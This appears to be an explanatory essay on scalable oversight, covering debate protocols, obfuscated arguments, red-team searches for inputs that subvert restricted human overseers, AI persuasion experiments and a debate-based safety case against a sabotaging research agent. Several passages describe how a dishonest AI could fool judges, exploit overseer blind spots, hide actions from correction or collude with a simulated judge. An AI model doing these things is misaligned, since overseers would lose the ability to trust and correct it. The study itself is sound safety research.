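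In the version they published at a conference in 2026, Recchia and colleagues write that their results cover only the simple methods and settings they tested, and are little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that oversight doesn't work. Experts also thought that only about 40% of the items in the paper's suggested AI-written research lists were likely to help. But the experiments do show that an overall score doesn't measure whether a judge can find the AI's errors. A judge who always agrees with an AI that is right 75% of the time scores 75% without reading the question. So does a judge who is right on 75% of the AI's correct answers and 75% of its mistakes. Only the second judge would stop a bad plan, and researchers can tell the two apart only by reporting scores for the AI's correct answers and its mistakes separately.

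Confirmation bias could also affect the people who decide whether to trust an overseer. Recchia and colleagues point out that someone evaluating whether a powerful model is aligned may already expect that it is, because the model is so competent and because her employer would like it to be aligned. She may have this bias even without seeing the model's answer. Developers who have spent years building a restricted overseer would be at similar risk.

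### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge may correctly reject a bad proof without finding the error in it. She might reject it because it looks clumsy, and she will do well as long as bad proofs look clumsy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that researchers can be more confident that an oversight method will work on new problems if they know whether judges find the actual error.

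FindTheFlaws is a collection of long worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. In most of the sets, experts marked or described the errors in the flawed solutions. A judge gets one score for deciding whether a solution is flawed and another for identifying the flaw. In one set of programming problems, the judge sees an argument that reaches the right verdict about a program but misidentifies the program's errors, and must explain what is wrong with the argument. The paper tested AI models as judges, but the same materials could test people.

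Annotated errors would also help explain why accuracy falls on harder problems, if it does. Judges may become less reliable without favouring either side, which would only add noise. Or debaters may find that false arguments win more often as questions get harder, so that training rewards dishonesty. Accuracy could be the same in both cases, but the systematic error in the second is far more dangerous.

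### What human judges did in later experiments

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who check the factual claims in AI output. An AI assistant made these people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. This small restriction on what they saw seems to have improved their judgement, which the researchers could detect because they had known answers to check it against.

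*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a study of 507 people, in which people judged more accurately after a debate. The researchers also tried to measure whether this benefit carried over to other questions. They chose topics on which about half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. A participant might read a debate about 1970s American policy on supersonic aviation, then judge whether an aircraft accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

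People in this part of the experiment were right 50.6% of the time before reading a debate and 58.4% of the time on the related question afterwards. The paper concludes that the benefit seems to transfer. The evidence is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the second figure (49% to 67%) includes the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers point out that people who answered a related question did about as well as those who answered the question under debate. But the interval for that difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the experiment could easily have missed a large loss of accuracy. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

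People in this experiment had some idea of when they were right. In the combined data from two of its groups, 61.3% of the judgements after a debate were correct. Among judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct, but only 27.6% of all judgements were that confident. Developers could use confidence to decide which answers to act on, as long as neither the people nor the AI systems they are judging learn to produce confident mistakes.

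### What a test of a restricted overseer would need

A test can break the circle only if its answers come from somewhere other than the perspective under test. For a restricted overseer this is often possible, because people who read the whole input can supply the answers. These people may share other weaknesses with the overseer, such as a bias that all humans have, so some of the answers should come from measurements or events. Value-laden questions may have no agreed answer, but researchers can sometimes check part of a judgement. In Irving and Askell's example, we may not know which job applicants an employer should call back, but most people agree that the choice shouldn't depend on an applicant's name.

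The judges in a test must also work under the restrictions they will have in use. In all the experiments with people described here, the judges could read whole sentences and usually whole arguments, and people who judge well with that much text may judge badly when they see only two words. The nearest precedent that Irving and Askell mention is the Factored Cognition project at Ought, an AI safety organisation, in which teams of people split up questions and put the answers back together. A test of restricted overseers would do this with much smaller pieces and score the answer to the whole question. Scoring each overseer on her own piece wouldn't be enough, because the group could miss the request's second meaning even if every piece was right.

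Other conditions of use matter as well. If overseers will know or guess what the AI thinks, they should know it in the test. If training will make the AI more persuasive, the test needs persuasive opponents. Irving and Askell worried most about experiments that make a method look safe when it isn't, and human debaters who are reluctant or unpractised liars could easily produce such a result. (Average accuracy also leaves open how overseers respond to rare inputs that someone has chosen to mislead them.)

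### From questions we can check to questions we can't

Even if a test meets all these conditions and the overseers do well, it contains only questions that somebody could answer. Developers want overseers for questions that nobody can answer, so the test questions can't be a fair sample of those.

To see what this does to the conclusion, let $s$ be the share of questions in use that someone could check, $a$ the overseers' accuracy on those, and $u$ their accuracy on the rest. Their overall accuracy is

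$$sa + (1-s)u.$$

The test measures $a$, but without further argument, $u$ could be anything between 0 and 1. If $s = 0.3$ and $a = 0.95$, overall accuracy could be as low as 28.5% or as high as 98.5%. A test with a million questions would give a more precise figure for $a$, but the range would stay just as wide.

The two kinds of question can differ even within one task. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, contrast crisp tasks, where a program can verify success, with the fuzzier qualities that people also care about. A program can verify that code passes its tests more easily than it can verify that the code will be maintainable. An overseer who is excellent at spotting code that fails might still be poor at spotting code that will cause trouble in five years.

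The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda on human judgement, *Cognitive Science*, assumes that an AI's output has a definite quality, $u$, that someone could know in theory, even if nobody can tell immediately. Researchers still need a reason to think $u$ is high.

### The case for carry-over

Some answers can't be checked today but can be checked later. Irving and Askell compare good judges with "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and stayed accurate for years, even though nobody could look up the answers when they made their predictions. This is evidence that good judgement can carry over to open questions. But events settled those questions fairly soon, and forecasters can learn from the results. Someone judging whether an AI is secretly biding its time may get no such feedback until it is too late.

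A steady trend would be stronger evidence. Researchers could run sandwiching experiments with increasingly hard questions and an increasingly large gap in ability between judge and AI. For a restricted overseer, they could keep the inputs at ten words while the whole task grew from a sentence to a page to a book. If accuracy hardly changed across a wide range, they would have some reason to expect it to hold slightly beyond that range. The evidence would be stronger still if the judges kept finding the actual errors, because that would explain the trend. People also change more slowly than AI systems, so a result about human judgement may stay true after the AI has improved.

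Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, looked for trends of this kind in four games in which a weaker AI system, the Guard, oversees a stronger one, the Houdini. The games included debate and finding a hidden backdoor in code. In all four, success depended on the systems' general ability. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the oversight success rate Engels and colleagues measured fell in every game as the Houdini grew stronger. A falling trend can still be useful, because developers can use it to work out how large a gap in ability between the two systems is acceptable.

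In the debate experiments, judges didn't do worse against more capable debaters, and more capable judges did better. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. If so, the trend is little evidence of how judges would do on questions to which none of them knows the answer.

Trends can also stop suddenly. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about their experiments with AI judges on code and logic, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. This fits Irving and Askell's earlier guess that there is such a threshold for people. If judges scored 90%, 88%, 86% and 84% as the gap between them and the AI grew in four equal steps, a straight line would predict 76% at the eighth step. But if there were a threshold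 at the sixth step, the judges could be guessing by the eighth, and the first four scores would be the same.

Developers also can't be sure where a new question falls on the trend. In an experiment, experts know how hard each question is because they can answer it. Nobody can answer the questions developers need the overseer for, so nobody knows whether they are slightly harder than the test questions or much harder. Developers have to estimate the difficulty, and a restricted overseer who doesn't notice what she is missing may report that a very hard question is easy.

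Still, this is better than asking the overseers whether they know enough. The developers can use everything they know to judge whether a trend will continue, and they can look for where it breaks down. Irving and Askell also thought that comparisons between methods might carry over to questions nobody can check better than absolute scores do. Researchers may be unable to show that a method is 90% accurate on such questions, but have good reason to think it beats another method. If people judge some kind of question badly, developers can stop the AI from claiming to answer it. Failures also carry over more easily than successes, because an overseer who misses the second meaning of a short request is unlikely to do better with a long one.

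## Can a search for failures show that the overseer is secure?

An overseer could answer nearly every test question correctly and still turn against the project after reading one particular phrase. An accuracy test would almost certainly miss that phrase, so Christiano proposed searching for attacks directly. Restricting the overseer makes the search more practical because there are fewer inputs to try.

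### How many inputs people can try

Christiano imagined testers who make up random queries and try them on a thoughtful AI researcher, whom they have briefed about every danger they can think of. A tester who tries one query every 30 seconds, forty hours a week, would try about 200,000 a year, and ten testers would try two million. Christiano suspected that testers who put a little effort into looking for dangerous queries would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as testers who chose them at random.

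| How much better than chance the testers search | Time for ten testers to match 10⁸ random queries | Time to match 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| No better | 50 years | 5 × 10²³ years |
| 10 times | 5 years | 5 × 10²² years |
| 1,000 times | 18 days | 5 × 10²⁰ years |

He concluded that it would be easy to test whether 10⁸ random queries contain an attack. Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, could do this while other people collected training data. He would be surprised if they found an attack on a careful overseer, but if they did, he thought developers could probably strengthen the overseer. These guesses, which were not based on measurements, are partly why he felt safe with 10⁸ inputs but not with 10³⁰. He didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

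His measure of complexity, $k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$, where $\mu(Q)$ is the chance of picking $Q$ at random, shows how far apart the two figures are. With logarithms to base 2, the complexity is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of queries that testers should expect to try before they hit on $Q$:

$$\log_2 10^{8} \approx 27, \qquad \log_2 10^{30} \approx 100.$$

Christiano felt safe at 27 bits and unsafe at 100. Ten testers reach about 21 bits in a year if they pick blindly, and about 31 if they do 1,000 times better. Hiring a hundred times as many people would add fewer than seven bits, so a larger budget doesn't get them far into the range where he was unsure.

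### What a clean search establishes

Suppose the testers try 10⁸ random queries and find no attack. If a share $p$ of random queries are attacks, the chance of this result is

$$(1-p)^{10^8} \approx e^{-10^8 p},$$

which is less than 5% whenever $p$ is more than about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that at most 3 random queries in 10⁸ are attacks.

That is a low rate, but an amplified system consults its overseers very often. Over 10¹² uses, that rate still allows 30,000 failures. Christiano once imagined a tree with ten levels and ten subquestions per person, which would contain about ten billion people. If they received queries like the ones in the test, answering a single question could involve 300 attacks, and voting among copies wouldn't prevent them.

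If the set of inputs is small enough, the testers can try every one and don't need statistics. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives exactly 10⁸ two-word phrases. At 30 seconds each, a hundred people working full time could try them all in a little over four years. (Drawing 10⁸ phrases at random would miss more than a third of the possible phrases, because many would come up more than once.) Nobody could try all of 10³⁰ inputs, which is a strong argument for a very severe restriction.

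Even a complete search can miss failures, because a person may respond differently to the same input on different days. For example, if merely thinking of Christiano's phrase "not playing solitaire" makes an overseer fail, she might read the first two words and complete the phrase in her head one day but not another. Developers can avoid this variation by recording her responses and using the recorded responses in her place.

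People also remember what they have read, so two inputs that are harmless separately might be harmful in succession. Christiano's definition of an attack covers such a sequence of messages. There are 10¹⁶ ordered pairs of inputs, or 53 bits, far too many to try.

### When something chooses the inputs

The limit of 3 in 10⁸ applies only to queries that arise in the same way as the test queries. Christiano extended his measure to cover other sources. If a source produces the query $Q$ with probability $\eta(Q)$, its complexity is

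$$k(\eta) = \max_Q \log_2 \frac{\eta(Q)}{\mu(Q)}.$$

This means that the source makes no query more than $2^{k(\eta)}$ times as likely as the random process does. The same must then be true of all attacks taken together, so the share of attacks among the source's queries is at most $2^{k(\eta)}\,p$. With $p$ at its upper limit, this gives:

| Selection behind the queries | Bits | Highest failure rate that a clean search allows |
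|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 in 100 million |
| Best of a thousand | 10 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Best of a million | 20 | 3 in 100 |
| Best of 33 million | 25 | Every query |

So at 25 bits of selection, the search gives no guarantee. A computer can easily apply about that much selection by generating 33 million candidate inputs and submitting the most promising one. Training on the overseer's approval also applies selection. But if the testers have tried every possible input, an adversary can choose only from inputs that have passed.

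For larger sets, Christiano relied on meta-execution, in which an adversary controls only the input to the whole system, while the copies of the overseer choose the wording of the pieces themselves. He hoped this would make attacks much harder but expected it would be difficult to tell whether it did.

### Recognising an attack

The argument so far has assumed that testers can recognize an attack. A tester has to read the overseer's response and judge whether it is cooperative. If she has the same blind spot as the overseer, she will record an attack as a pass.

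Suppose a set of inputs contains 1,000 attacks and the testers can recognise 990 of them. They find all 990, and the developers strengthen the overseer against each one. The next search finds nothing, but the ten attacks that nobody on the project can recognise remain. Training could still favour behaviour that uses them, because neither the overseer nor the testers will flag it.

Christiano discussed a hard case, in which people answer a question immediately but can't explain their answer any further. For a few such questions, the answer may be badly wrong. For example, a thought experiment about simulations and torture might upset someone into answering irrationally. He suggested varying the details of the question, asking similar questions, looking for reasons to distrust the intuition, and treating the reaction as only one piece of evidence. If none of this exposed a problem, he wasn't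 sure what would justify calling the reaction a vulnerability. But a fact that nobody on the project knows could justify it.

The discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* gives an example of such a shared error. If the whole field of linguistics were wrong about some concept, everyone helping with a translation might make the same mistake. One participant conceded that repeating the work with different random choices wouldn't correct the mistake, but thought that feedback on the finished translation might. Somebody would then have to find the faulty step. A programmer debugging ordinary translation software can use her own sense of the language to judge what each part of the program produced. Restricted overseers can't, because splitting up the task took that sense away.

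Testers can do it, since the restriction doesn't apply to them. They can also spend longer on an input than the overseer does. Another participant argued that we should ask whether a community of AI researchers with plenty of time could train a person to notice an ambiguity, not whether she would notice it on her own in fifteen minutes. This is an advantage of a small set, but spending an hour on each of 10⁸ inputs would still take 50,000 working years. The researchers would have to choose which inputs to spend that time on, and a shared blind spot would affect that choice too.

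The best reply is that some failures are obvious from what the overseer does. Wei Dai gave the example of an AI system asked to make money. It doesn't know that the user thinks hacking is wrong, so it hacks into the user's bank without being detected. Christiano classed this as a failure of competence, like misreading a request. It would be different if the system had hidden the hack to avoid correction, or had cut back the usual ways of keeping people informed. He thought a system could more plausibly avoid this second kind of failure, because it is a failure of commission, which requires the system to do something in particular.

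Failures of commission should also be easier to recognise. A tester needs no special insight to notice that an overseer has ignored an instruction or repeated a threat in a message to another copy. A program could check for some of these failures, for instance by comparing the messages sent with those logged.

But a restricted overseer often gives only a one-word answer or chooses between two pointers. If it has stopped cooperating, it can do harm by answering "no" when a copy asks "any danger?", and that answer doesn't look hostile. To catch this, the tester has to know the right answer. This may be easy if the question is self-contained, because she can see everything the overseer saw. If the answer depends on what the rest of the group is doing, she can't judge it by looking at one input. A search can therefore give good evidence that no input in the set makes the overseer openly destructive,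 but much weaker evidence that none makes it give a wrong answer that looks harmless.

### How far AI can move people

Christiano made his guesses before AI systems could argue fluently with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

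The AI systems moved people about 14 points more than the neutral chat did. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. The humans included world-championship debaters, who had prepared in advance and could win cash bonuses of £1,000. Some debaters came back for a second round after practising against the AI that had beaten them. In that round, the researchers also limited some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' speed and message length:

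| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with the unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points less |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points less |
| Limited AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points less |

The limits removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters, but the limited AI still moved people by roughly ten points. Hackenburg and colleagues think the unlimited AI did better because it made more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 for the limited version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor.

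Participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Testers who wait until they feel deceived may therefore miss many attacks. Red teams, however, would be looking for deception and could check claims, which the participants had little reason to do.

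In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the conversations about charity, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on new donations. This is only slightly reassuring for developers, since an overseer who is misled for five minutes may approve something dangerous in that time.

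The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier study with nearly 77,000 participants, which found that researchers could train very small models to be as persuasive as huge ones. An adversary could therefore cheaply apply far more selection than the human testers in Christiano's estimate.

### From 55 words to ten

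These participants were members of the public discussing policy or charity, not overseers, and changing someone's opinion of a policy is much easier than getting a well-briefed researcher to sabotage her own project. But the experiments do show that ordinary text can shift people's judgement substantially, and that people often can't tell when the text is false.

The messages were also much longer than anything a restricted overseer would read. Saunders estimated that 10³⁰ possible inputs allow about 38 words of typical English, so even the limited AI's 55-word messages come from a larger set than the one Christiano considered unsafe. At 10⁸ inputs, the overseer reads about ten words, which is barely enough for one factual claim. If persuasion depends mainly on the number of claims, this limit should prevent most persuasion. But ten words is far below the range the researchers tested, and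 they changed message length and speed together, so the experiment can't show what a limit on length would do by itself.

A limit on length may also do little against attacks that don't work by persuasion, since a threat or an odd phrase that happens to upset someone can be very short. Developers have to rely on searching the set for these attacks.

The restriction protects against persuasion only if the short inputs stay separate. An overseer who answers one ten-word query every 30 seconds reads nearly 10,000 words in an eight-hour day, several times as much as the unlimited AI wrote in a typical conversation. An adversary that controlled many queries in a row could make a long argument ten words at a time if the overseer remembered the earlier queries. Developers could make this harder by mixing in queries from unrelated tasks, or prevent it by using a recorded list of responses, which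 has no memory.

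## Can a protocol reduce what must be assumed about the human?

Even after a thorough search, an overseer will probably still give some wrong answers that look harmless. Researchers can allow for these errors by assuming that she is wrong no more than a certain fraction of the time, and designing an oversight method that provably works if this is true. Developers would then only have to show that the assumption holds, which might be easier than showing that her whole perspective is good enough.

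The original theory of debate assumed much more. Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, to work out which questions a debate could settle in principle. They proved that perfect debaters can lead a judge with little time to the right answer on problems far too large for her to work through. But they assumed that she judges each small question correctly. Debate speeds up her decisions without improving them, so if her judgement is bad, debate produces the same errors faster. It is also hard to test whether debate reproduces her decisions, because researchers can compare a trained system with decisions that take a person an hour, but not with decisions that would take her a billion years.

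### The human as an oracle

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, makes the assumption about the human explicit. He models her as an oracle, a box that answers questions and whose inner workings we ignore:

$$H : X \to \Delta Y.$$

Here $X$ is the set of questions, $Y$ the set of answers, and $\Delta Y$ the set of probability distributions over answers. Irving uses distributions because a person may answer the same question differently on different occasions. For a restricted overseer, $X$ is the small, fixed set of inputs.

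A verifier $M$ is a procedure that consults the human many times and combines her answers, usually as a tree with her answers at the tips of the branches. $M(H)$ is the result of running $M$ with the human $H$. Running $M$ in full would require consulting her too many times, and debate is a way to reach the same result by following only a few branches. If $M(H)$ is unsafe, even a perfect debate will give an unsafe answer, so the safety argument depends on the claim that $M(H)$ is safe.

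$M$ can deal with random errors by asking the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer. This makes a systematic error worse:

| Chance that a single answer is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 98% |
| 30% | 22% | 2% |

(These figures assume the answers are independent.) If the human usually gets a question wrong, $M$ has to reach the truth through different questions. Irving thought it was a lot to expect $M$ to always do this.

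### Errors in unknown places

He therefore starts with a procedure that would be safe if the human made no errors, or only random ones. He then adds an assumption about her systematic errors and looks for a protocol that is safe whenever the assumption is true. His candidate is

$$P_{x\sim\mu}\big(H \text{ is wrong on } x\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

This means that if we draw a question $x$ from the distribution $\mu$, the chance that the human is wrong about it is at most $\varepsilon$. The assumption limits only the share of wrong answers, so the errors may all favour the same side and may fall on the questions where they do the most damage. Irving hoped that if developers knew where the errors were, they could deal with them by other means.

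His protocol is a debate in which Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may reject some of the human's answers and replace them with whatever he likes, but he may do this on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, measured by $\mu$.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so Bob may reject answers to ten of them. Alice offers 25 pieces of evidence, each resting on a different question, and wins if at least 13 are left after Bob's rejections. If the human confirms all 25, Bob can overturn ten, which leaves 15, and Alice wins. She is sure to win as long as the human confirms at least 23. If Alice instead offers a chain of five steps that must all be right, Bob can win by overturning one, even if the human has made no mistake.

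The rule protects against false statements because Bob can use his ten rejections to correct the human's actual errors, as long as there are no more than ten. However, it also causes many true statements to lose. Irving concluded that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement survives an $\varepsilon$-fraction of errors. With realistic debaters, he expected that the protocol could guard only against sets of errors simple enough to describe efficiently.

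Bob also has to choose his rejections before he sees how the debate unfolds. A full list would be far too long, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the main question. When the debate reaches a question for the human, Cliff decides whether to reject her answer, and the protocol then resets him. The protocol also tests Cliff on random questions from $\mu$ to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. Cliff has to work out in advance which answers will matter, and Irving thought this could be very hard.

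### Which questions, and how many errors?

The assumption means little until $\mu$ is specified. It could be the natural distribution of questions people receive, or the distribution of questions that trained debaters choose to ask. A person can be reliable on the first and unreliable on the second. Suppose a restricted overseer has $10^8$ possible inputs, all equally likely under the natural distribution. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, she may be wrong on 100,000 of them. If debaters use only 50,000 inputs, in the worst case all of these could be among the 100,000, and she would answer wrongly every time.

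Developers can record which questions the debaters ask. But the distribution of questions changes during training, and a dishonest debater has an incentive to shift it towards questions that the human gets wrong.

Wei Dai asked in the comments how anyone could verify $\varepsilon$ by experiment, since many of the questions have no independent answer to compare with the human's. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts with plenty of time. If they also know $\mu$, they can use these answers to estimate $\varepsilon$. Otherwise they could increase $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on its task, then reduce it a little, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

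Developers who tuned $\varepsilon$ in this way would learn how many errors their method can tolerate, but not how many the human makes. If the method tolerates an error rate of 0.1% and hers is 1%, the guarantee doesn't apply.

Dai also doubted that many questions have arguments that would survive Bob's rejections. He imagined replacing the human with a device that can tell whether any computer program will ever finish. A debate about one program depends on a tiny fraction of the device's possible answers, so Bob could reject every relevant one. Irving's reply did not address this. Restricted overseers face the same problem. If Bob may overturn answers to 100,000 inputs, an argument by majority of evidence must draw on more than 200,000 different inputs, even if every answer favours Alice. A large group of overseers could cover that many inputs, but few claims have that much separate evidence.

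Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the model of human error was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and manipulation produces errors in a particular direction. Irving's assumption allows errors in any direction, but $\varepsilon$ may rise when a debater learns to manipulate the human, so a value developers measured beforehand would be too low.

### Flaws that nobody can find

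Debate can fail even when the human never makes a mistake. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debates about physics questions with human judges and human debaters. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that contains a fatal error but is so large that neither debater can find the error. They called these obfuscated arguments.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a large number that is very hard to factorise. An efficient test shows that it isn't prime, so both debaters know that it has factors. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that there is no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. If he picks one, the dishonest debater splits it into claims about smaller ranges, and the honest debater still can't tell which is false. The judge will almost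 always end up examining a range that contains no factor.

This argument looks suspicious because a search through ranges is nothing like a normal proof. Barnes and Christiano worried more about arguments that look honest. In their recipe, a dishonest debater repeatedly asserts related subclaims, each of which is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 0.1%. The debater can use the false subclaims to defend the wrong answer without knowing which ones are false.

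The judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other says probably contains a mistake somewhere. She would see the same thing if the argument were sound and the critic were lying. In an honest argument about physics, the debaters' estimates for the final claims differed by at most a few percentage points, such as 96% against nearly 100%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

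Their explanation of why this happens also applies to restricted overseers. An expert may know an answer through concepts and experience that a layperson lacks. To convince the layperson, she has to replace these with many small steps, and her expertise may not help her find a mistake among them. An overseer who reads ten words at a time needs even smaller steps, so arguments become longer and flaws easier to hide. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that only a large number of flaws would make it fail.

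### Letting the critic be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the critic has to do. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is, and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches a question the human can answer.

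Along the way, the protocol checks whether Bob's probabilities for the subclaims fit the probability he gave to the larger claim. Alice gains points if they don't fit and she predicted the direction of the error. She loses points if she predicted the wrong direction. Bob's score is always the opposite of hers.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. This is consistent with giving the main claim no chance of being true, but it gives each subclaim a 90% chance. If the human judges the next question and Alice says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when her chosen subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is

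$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

She can't profit from a flaw that she can't locate either.

But Bob can use the same method against an honest argument. If all ten subclaims are true and the main claim needs every one of them, he can say that exactly one is false. Alice will gain only 0.1 by correcting him, although he was completely wrong about the main claim. If each subclaim splits into ten more, he can reduce his error on each to 0.01, and so on at each further level.

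The protocol therefore needs arguments in which small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose each subclaim has at most a chance $t$ of having the opposite answer. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, however these changes are connected,

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\, t.$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example about whether most studies support a drug. Suppose eight of twelve studies support it. If two of the eight, chosen at random, showed the opposite, the majority would disappear. Each of the eight then has a 1/4 chance of changing and the conclusion is certain to change, so $\rho$ is 4. In the chain of ten necessary subclaims, changing one at random is enough to change the conclusion. Each then has a 1/10 chance of changing, so $\rho$ is 10, the worst possible value for ten subclaims.

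The difference grows with depth. With five levels, training needs roughly $4^5 \approx 1{,}000$ debates to get a useful signal if $\rho$ is 4, but $10^5 = 100{,}000$ if $\rho$ is 10.

### What the theorem requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can guarantee herself a certain minimum reward, whatever Bob does, under these conditions:

- She can correctly answer the main question and every subquestion in her argument.
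- Her argument is $\rho$-stable at every point that the debate might reach.
- The human's answers to the final questions are correct.

If Alice can't meet the first two conditions, even a true claim may lose. But if she is often wrong, some Bob can provably keep her average reward low, whether or not her argument is stable. This Bob needs more computation than Alice, but not vastly more if each claim has few subclaims. The protocol therefore needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe.

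Together these results mean that Alice does best by answering correctly, but the conditions are demanding. Let $d$ be the number of levels. In the game analyzed here, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds, and the game is at equilibrium when neither can gain much by changing strategy. If the first two conditions each hold on all but a fraction $\delta/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions, Alice is right more than $1-5\delta$ of the time at equilibrium. With $\rho = 4$, five levels and $\delta = 1\%$, she is right more than 95% of the time, but each condition may fail on only about two questions in a million.

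The proof also doesn't show how to find Bob. It constructs him with a procedure that nobody can run because it needs the true answers, so ordinary training would have to discover a similar strategy. The upper limit on his size contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each split, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. Stable arguments tend to need many pieces of evidence, so $q$ may be large.

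Bob must also have access to the same knowledge and methods as Alice. If Alice were much stronger, she might make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a plain-language account of the protocol, Irving said that Alice and Bob could be the same or similar models and that Bob could examine Alice's thoughts.

Barnes was impressed by the proof but said that it doesn't solve her original examples. She had always thought it possible to reject every argument that might be obfuscated and so avoid being fooled. The hard part is accepting honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones. She also mentioned Christiano's example of a system that learns to translate without supervision and may know things it can't support with a compact, stable argument. Such knowledge is much like the knowledge of French that a group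 of restricted overseers loses.

It may also be hard to tell whether an argument is stable. The 2025 version built stable arguments from independent pieces of evidence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* stresses that, as the 2025 version admits, nobody can verify this independence by asking the oracles. Three of the authors later found an error in the main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Their correction, in a July 2026 revision, allows subclaims to fail together as long as each one is unlikely to fail. Stating an assumption this precisely at least lets other people find mistakes in it.

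There is little experimental evidence so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe what they call the first end-to-end test of the protocol, using language models on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They present it as a study of misaligned incentives, although they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

The theorem treats the human as always right about the final questions, and this assumption matters most for restricted overseers. The commenter Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always found negative-sounding claims improbable. Irving replied that such a bias can make the full computation unsafe even before debate is used to speed it up. He hoped to combine prover-estimator debate with his method for tolerating human errors, but wasn't confident about what could then be proved.

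### The human in a safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where its developers plan to use it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They make four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
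2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. Its error rate stays low in use, because training continues.
4. It can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The assumption about people supports the second claim. Developers can't check the agent's answers directly, so they compare the debate with a hypothetical computation $M$, which explores every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge each path. They must also argue that $M$ would mostly give true answers. Buhl and colleagues expect random human errors to average out during training, so they require only that systematic error stay within some limit. The human judges' verdicts must be close enough to the truth, and the AI model that simulates the judges must match them closely enough. The simulated judge might misrepresent people deliberately, perhaps in collusion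 with the agent.

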